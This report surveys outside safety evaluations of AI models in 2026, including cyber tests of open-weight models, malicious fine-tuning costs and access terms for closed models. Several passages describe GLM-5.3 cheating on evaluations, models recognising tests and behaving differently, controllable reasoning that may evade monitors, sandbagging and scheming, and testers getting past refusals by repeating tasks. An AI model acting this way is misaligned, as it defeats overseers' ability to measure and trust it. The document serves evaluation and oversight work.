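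Wallace and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together reach High or Critical. A developer that compares its model only with the previous open release would miss the cumulative increase.

It is unclear whether any developer or outsider has repeated the full method on a 2026 model, but the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI adopts the idea. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models that work with biological sequences instead of conversation, assumes a similar attacker, one who can fine-tune the models on public data or use their internal activity.

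Many outside tests still examine models as released. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44 per cent of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16 per cent. These figures measure the models' current behaviour, not their worst case after further training.

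### Who else could run such a test

The seven-figure budget is what the hypothetical attacker is assumed to have, not what OpenAI spent on its experiment. When reviewers asked about costs, OpenAI clarified its assumptions and left cost estimates for later. A rough calculation can still show how computing cost grows with model size.

Running a model is the easier part. The compressed weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta designed its 816-billion-parameter open model to run on Apple desktop computers, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a software directory entry, lists its smallest download at 626 gigabytes. Loading it would nearly fill the memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips, before counting the memory needed to process text.

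Training takes far more memory, because the computer must also store how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb for conventionally fine-tuning a whole model is 16 bytes per parameter. The table applies this rule to three models, using 80-gigabyte chips at the same assumed price of $2 an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Chips needed | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 24 | $35,000 |
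| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 164 | $236,000 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 220 | $317,000 |

These figures could be too low, because reinforcement learning needs extra chips to generate the model's attempts and failed runs cost as much as successful ones. They could also be too high, because methods that train only a small add-on to the model need much less memory. Still, $1 million would rent, for about three months, enough chips to hold Ergo in memory during training. A government institute or a well-funded non-profit could afford that, but most university groups could not.

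Software is becoming less of an obstacle. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced public tools for fine-tuning Meta's model and training it with reinforcement learning. Ergo may be harder to work with. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily companies could initially run the model themselves, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

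Data and people may be harder to obtain than computing power. OpenAI could draw on private biology datasets and on the browsing data behind its Deep Research product. For TroubleshootingBench, it collected more than 100 laboratory protocols from scientists, kept 52, and had 12 independent experts with PhDs take the test to set a baseline. Another 19 did the same for ProtocolQA. The paper lists five authors and about 30 other people who helped or commented, including specialists in browsing, fine-tuning and cybersecurity tests. An outside team would need biologists, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire engineers who know reinforcement learning at this scale.

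A smaller team could still do part of the work by testing a version without refusals, giving it a good browser and other tools, and training it on public data. For gpt-oss, removing refusals and adding browsing accounted for most of the gain in biology. The same may not hold for a model close to a threshold, where a few more points could change the finding.

### How strong an attacker to imitate

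Whether a cheaper test is good enough depends on the attacker it is meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, found that developers rarely describe this attacker precisely. Among 12 published safety policies, one of the clearest descriptions came from the coding company Magic, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no description.

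Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, with each attribute divided into four or five tiers. Developers would fill in this profile before testing and match their elicitation to it. Prompting might be enough to represent an attacker with basic technical skills, but representing one who can change a model's weights requires fine-tuning.

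OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but no novice could have carried out the training in the gpt-oss study. The assumed attacker is an expert in AI who may know little biology, or one member of a group whose other members need the help. Wallace and colleagues point out that building some of the datasets also took more biological knowledge than a novice would have. The result is therefore closer to an upper bound on what a novice working alone could get.

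OpenAI had reason to imitate a well-funded attacker, because thresholds exist because of rare and very destructive attacks, and those have sometimes been expensive. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, however, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend on computing.

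The plots are also a poor guide to open-weight models because an attacker can download a version that someone else paid to train. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. It notes that OpenAI's review treated this case as out of scope. The relevant budget for an open release is therefore that of the richest group likely to publish a modified version, whatever the group's intentions.

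That standard is hard for an outside tester to meet, but it applies mainly to claims that a model is below a danger threshold. A team that spends $50,000 and finds no dangerous ability has learned something about attackers with similar means, but very little about a start-up with $5 million. If the team does find the ability, its small budget makes the result more worrying, because many more people could afford to do the same.

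## Outside tests of Chinese open-weight models in 2026

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese developers, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested several of them for hacking ability. The institutes mostly tested the models as released, without the further training OpenAI had given gpt-oss, and measured how far they trailed the best closed models. These results rank the models, but judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold requires further assumptions, which differ from test to test.

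### The British study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. The institute chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it was released.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years of security experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude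 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

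UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not stay on course through a long task. The second problem held back gpt-oss, and someone with the weights might fix it with better software or more training. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is therefore poor evidence that it could get no further.

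Overall, the results put the two models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models the institute tested in 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a compiled program works), but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the task a few times.

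The institute did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models and says its set-up probably underestimates them slightly. "Slightly" is a judgement, because the study did not measure the elicitation gap. The two models still matched the same closed models when the institute allowed 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit, and used a larger set of 96 tasks. This supports the ranking, but the open and closed models may both have improved with the bigger budget, so it does not show the most GLM-5.2 can do.

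A lag measured at equal numbers of tokens may overstate the difference between what two attackers could do with the same money. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck in the same place, but they can make a rare success likely.

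### How CAISI used the weights of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so no Z.ai filter could block a question and nobody could change the model between tests. It used a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to its own customers. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up error was lowering the model's performance.

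CAISI could also have fine-tuned the model or removed its refusals, but it did neither. It had white-box access but ran what was essentially a black-box test. This probably made little difference in the hacking tests, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. The model did refuse most of 30 requests with an explicitly malicious purpose.

It is harder to estimate how much ordinary prompting lowers scores. On mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which only set out a format for the answer, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI mentions no such prompt for hacking tasks, where a better one might also have raised scores.

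Outside assessors who use their own tests can guard against leaked answers as well as poor elicitation. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

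Biology received less attention. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, which is evidence of weaker refusals but doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A test by the non-profit SaferAI comes closer to answering that. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of them.

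### Turning scores into months

UK AISI measured the lag by finding an older closed model with similar scores. CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory, to combine many benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, chosen to fit all the results as well as possible:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The lag is the time since closed models reached the open model's score.

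The scale measures models relative to each other and has no threshold for dangerous capability. A refusal or a bad prompt lowers a model's estimated ability just as a real weakness would.

The size of the lag depends heavily on what the testers measure. CAISI (2026) found in May that V4-Pro was about eight months behind on benchmarks from five fields, while UK AISI found it five months behind on narrow tasks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

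| Tester | Model | What was measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All benchmarks | About 6 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | All benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
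| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |

GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models that came before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest gains UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether later open-weight models would make similar gains.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the two institutes had about a week with the model and could not download its weights.

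Their main test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software along with the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

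Small differences on this test warrant caution because the same model's reported score has varied. CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. The rise to 24 per cent is about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

The gap at the top of the scale is much larger. Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. If the tasks are treated as independent tries, the 95 per cent upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate, as the institutes tested it that week, is about 7 per cent.

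On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed points out that reaching step 17 is less than half the work, because later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps.

One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The best closed models had finished the network in six and seven runs out of ten. For a claim about what Kimi K3 can do, the single success matters more than the average. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They added that the simulation has no defenders, does not penalise a model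 for setting off alarms and deliberately includes a route for the attack.

### When the closed models get the better test

The institutes could examine the closed American models more thoroughly than the open-weight Kimi K3, although open-weight models are usually easier for outsiders to examine thoroughly. By special arrangement, they tested the American models with system-level safeguards, such as live filters, switched off. They could run only selected tests on Kimi K3, and they attribute this limit to "the specifics" of how it was hosted.

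This weakened the comparison less than one might expect, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks. Filters can make tests of a public API hard to interpret by blocking attempts and hiding what a model can do, but both sides of the comparison were largely free of this problem.

The tests still differed in elicitation and coverage across models. CAISI's overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models draw on more tasks from more areas, so the Kimi K3 estimate has a wider margin of error. Nobody outside Moonshot could fine-tune the model yet. If the unequal access distorted the ranking, it probably made Kimi K3 look weaker than it is. Unequal access alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 tasks to none.

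The ranking also does not reflect what the public could use that summer. The public versions of the American models had safeguards on, and the institutes did not compare those versions with Kimi K3. A would-be attacker might have got more help from Kimi K3, even though it was the weaker model.

The test before the weights came out was the last one that could influence the release, but it was the most limited of the institutes' tests that summer. A stronger finding that the model was below the threshold would have required either earlier access to the weights or a version that Moonshot had fine-tuned to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

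### Tests after the weights came out

Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights and a technical report. UK AISI had said it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once this happened, but it is unclear whether AISI has published the results. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still rests on the preliminary tests.

GLM-5.3 is a better example of how outsiders test a model they can download. Z.ai published its weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and at least five organisations reported hacking tests within ten weeks. CAISI reported first, on 17 September, and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. They work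 for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and restricted access to its own model, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Because the weights were public, other groups could check it without asking either company for access.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The firm also caught the model cheating in other evaluations (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Because those evaluations were separate, the cheating does not invalidate the three successes, but it is a good reason to read the transcript of a success before counting it.

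Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). GLM-5.3's weights were released only ten weeks after GLM-5.2, so any reassurance that the tests of GLM-5.2 gave about open-weight models in general did not last long.

The most concrete result came from Epoch AI. When developers fix a security flaw, the fix is sometimes public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox is real software that millions of people use, so judging the risk of an actual attack from this test takes much less guesswork than judging it from a test on a simulated network.

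### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability

On 24 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

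Moonshot then used its own unpublished test to measure the effect of the removal. The model receives source code, a short hint and a compiled program, and must exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel to run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 per cent for the released version.

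The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker could make up for much of this by trying more often. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in about 54 per cent of single attempts and the released version in about 43 per cent. With five attempts instead of three, the released version would then solve about 94 per cent of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solves in three. Extra attempts would narrow the gap less than this in practice, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released version may be unable to solve some of them.

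The 81 per cent and Kimi K3's zero out of 41 come from different tests, with different software, information and numbers of attempts, so they don't by themselves show that the new model is vastly more dangerous. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor on hacking even after the removal. But without K3's score on Moonshot's test or K3.1 Pro's on ExploitBench, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the tests.

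### What outsiders with the weights could check

Anyone with the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro can test both models on ExploitBench and in a simulated network under identical conditions. The results would show whether K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, and by how much. Standard coding tests would show whether Moonshot preserved the general skills it intended to.

Outsiders cannot check the 9.5-point effect because Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version. K3 is a poor substitute because Moonshot's launch post describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. A difference between the two could come from that extra training, the removal of data, or both. Moonshot could make this check possible by giving a few trusted testers the unfiltered version.

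Outside testers also cannot easily verify Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A fair check would need those closed models with their filters off, and downloading K3.1 Pro does not provide that access.

Even if the claim is true, it is only about how the model ranks against others. A model could exceed a danger threshold and still satisfy Moonshot's rule if equally capable closed models had been public for three months, even with strict filters on those closed models.

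### Whether further training brings removed knowledge back

The main test of filtered training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data stripped of text related to biological threats. It then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities.

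This differs sharply from the unlearning experiments, in which Che and colleagues restored suppressed biology knowledge with short fine-tuning runs. A model that never saw the material has to learn it from scratch, which takes more data and computing. But *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so a search tool can make up for part of what filtering removes.

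The result is less reassuring about K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, which built on an existing model. What K3 had already learned about security is probably still in the weights, and modest fine-tuning might bring it out. Hacking also relies less on isolated facts than answering biology questions does. A model that can read and write complex code has most of the skills it needs for hacking, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. K3.1 Pro still solved 81 per cent of the tasks, so there may not be much lost ability to restore.

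Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security data would show how long the reduction lasts. The most informative design would give K3 the same training, to separate recovered ability from newly taught ability. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and by the rule of thumb applied earlier to gpt-oss and Ergo, conventional fine-tuning of a model this large would need about 560 chips, costing roughly $800,000 a month. Training only a small add-on would be much cheaper, but failing to restore the ability that way would be weaker evidence that it is gone.

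### From a ranking to a threshold

Neither institute named a threshold in these studies or a score that would cross one, but their results can be compared with published definitions. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Kimi K3's one complete run does not meet that level because nobody was defending the network. The run does support a claim that the model crosses a lower threshold, set at unaided attacks on small and poorly protected networks.

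GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits are stronger evidence for OpenAI's High level, since browser makers put great effort into security, but a working exploit is only one part of an attack. The exploits fall short of the Critical level, which requires a model to find unknown flaws in many hardened systems, because they targeted flaws with published fixes, which show where the flaws are.

Evaluators can also use a ranking to apply a threshold finding about one model to another. If Opus 4.6 is above some threshold for hacking, GLM-5.2 probably is too, because the two performed about equally on narrow tasks and UK AISI's test, if anything, underestimated GLM-5.2. The inference is weaker on the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6.

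Even if Opus 4.6 were below the threshold, the match would show only that GLM-5.2 as released is also below the threshold. Anthropic can keep Opus 4.6 in the form it tested, but anyone can train GLM-5.2 further. Neither institute tried this, though it would have required only computing power and staff, and no permission from Z.ai.

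## Special access to closed models before and after release

Outsiders who want to fine-tune a closed model or test it without its safeguards usually need the developer's permission. Developers give this special access to a few testers, mostly in the weeks before a release. The developer chooses which version testers receive, how long they can use it and what they can publish, and these choices affect what testers can establish from their findings.

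### What selected testers can get

The table lists six kinds of special access, the mistake each helps a tester avoid, and what the tester must still take on trust.

| Access | Mistake it helps avoid | What the tester takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Reading a refusal as a lack of ability | That removing the refusals did not weaken the model |
| Live filters off | Reading a block, or a weaker model's answer, as the model's own failure | That every filter is off, including any that leave no trace |
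| Raw reasoning | Misjudging why the model failed | That the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Earlier checkpoints | Missing an ability or habit that later training hid | That the developer did not leave out the revealing ones |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Missing an ability that prompts do not bring out | That the interface trained the model as the tester asked |
| Internal results | Missing what the developer's own tests found | That the results are complete and correct |

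*model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, treats the first two as the minimum outside testers should get. Neither does much to address sandbagging or poor elicitation.

A tester may not be able to tell from a version's name which safeguards remain. In its September system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and as relaxing certain safeguards for vetted users in another. It also mentions a separate helpful-only version. A tester who receives "Mythos" should therefore ask exactly which safeguards Anthropic has switched off.

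Anthropic shows ordinary customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, but METR (2026) could see the reasoning itself when it tested Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning helps testers distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

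Anthropic can also check a model's internal activity, which outsiders with only API access cannot do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's alignment audits of Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's scoring, in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Because the figure comes from alignment audits, the rate on a biology or hacking test could be quite different.

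### The version tested and the version released

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API and wrote up its observations on 23 September. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. METR had tested a snapshot, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report, so the released version may have had more training.

METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The first finding probably applies to the released version too, because further training usually makes a model more capable. The second is less likely to hold for that version, because METR could not have tested any improvements made after September.

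Findings about refusals can go out of date even faster. OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals while SecureBio was testing the model, so a tester with only the earlier variant would have described safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced.

A system card can mix results from several versions of a model. Anthropic says that its own evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used the final snapshots unless the card states otherwise, while outside evaluators tested "different iterations", which were versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A difference between an internal score and an external score may therefore come from the model versions as well as the tests.

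After release, testers can partly check whether the public model matches the one they assessed by running the same harmless tasks on it. Similar scores would suggest that its general ability had not changed much, but would not prove that the weights were identical. To repeat the dangerous-capability tests, they would again need a version with fewer filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos, but this is not the same as access to a helpful-only version.

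Even if the tested model matches the one released, the assessment can later become outdated. UK AISI suggests testing again after a significant change, such as a new search tool, a longer context window or an interface for fine-tuning. It adds that outside developments, such as better software for running the model as an agent, can justify a new test even if the developer has changed nothing.

### How long testers get

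Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is at most a quarter of the 20 business days in the paper's lowest access level. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio had under three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Because METR had only ten days, it based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. This was a reasonable use of the time, but it made METR's finding depend heavily on what the developer provided.

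Testers have little time partly because they usually want the final or near-final model, so a longer test can delay the release. Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. Developers who cannot give every model a long test can prioritize the models closest to a threshold, for which the Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable.

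### What internal results can change

Internal results help testers catch errors in a developer's argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report along with non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

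Private figures mattered more in August. In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

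In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public wording would have had less reason to suspect this.

Some developers vouch for internal results without sharing them. OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an attestation makes it less likely that the company is withholding a much higher score, and would embarrass the company if it proved false. But METR had to trust OpenAI to have checked the right results and to have a sensible standard for what counted as a contradiction.

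Even with full results and transcripts, outside assessors may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if the developer hasn't said what result would cross it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Thirteen of the 16 people working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but asked what score would have reached it.

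### What earlier checkpoints show

By the time a model is final, its developer has noticed problems and trained them away. This training sometimes fixes the cause of a problem, but it may only hide the problem. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that earlier checkpoints can help outsiders tell which happened.

Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and testers cannot understand its reasoning. A checkpoint from the middle of training may not yet meet both conditions. For example, it might reason openly about misleading its graders but stop doing so by the final version.

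If the developer notices worrying reasoning and trains the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, the final model's reasoning will look clean, but the tester cannot tell whether the model has changed its behaviour or only what it writes. When the developer does this many times, it becomes hard to distinguish from directly training the model to hide bad reasoning. The final model's raw reasoning is therefore better evidence if the tester also knows what the developer did whenever something worrying appeared.

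Comparing checkpoints could also help with capability tests. If one checkpoint solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and a later one solves 20 per cent, the drop probably reflects more than an accidental loss of skill. The tester should look for new refusals, sandbagging or a deliberate attempt to remove the ability.

Apollo describes three levels of assessment. Testers start with the checkpoints alone, then examine the training data and the model's attempts during training, and finally review a record of the developer's decisions. The data can show whether training rewarded the model for bad behaviour, which tests of a checkpoint cannot establish.

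Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Researchers have not yet seen a scheming model emerge on its own, so nobody knows how best to test for one. The practical case for testing during training is stronger, because testers can examine earlier checkpoints without delaying the release.

### What the rules require

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues explain, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, but the code does not specify which methods belong under each. Their three access levels are meant to fill that gap. The code is more specific about time, giving 20 business days as an example of a sufficient period for most evaluations.

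Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore evaluate a model even if its developer has turned away a private tester.

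The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models are the most likely to fall into that category. The code accepts publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access after release. Evaluators then have the model itself, but not the developer's internal results or a chance to test before release.

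AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, sets what it calls "minimum operating conditions". According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. Like the EU code, however, AEF-1 does not specify when each method is necessary.

The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026. The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

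The Accord is voluntary, and an audit of internal controls need not test what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a company follows its procedure for biological risk without receiving a helpful-only model. Whether the Accord strengthens threshold claims will depend largely on what auditors examine.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment in full.

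Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this access by listing three limits of testing only the final checkpoint:

- Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and controls as on the model.
- A model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently.

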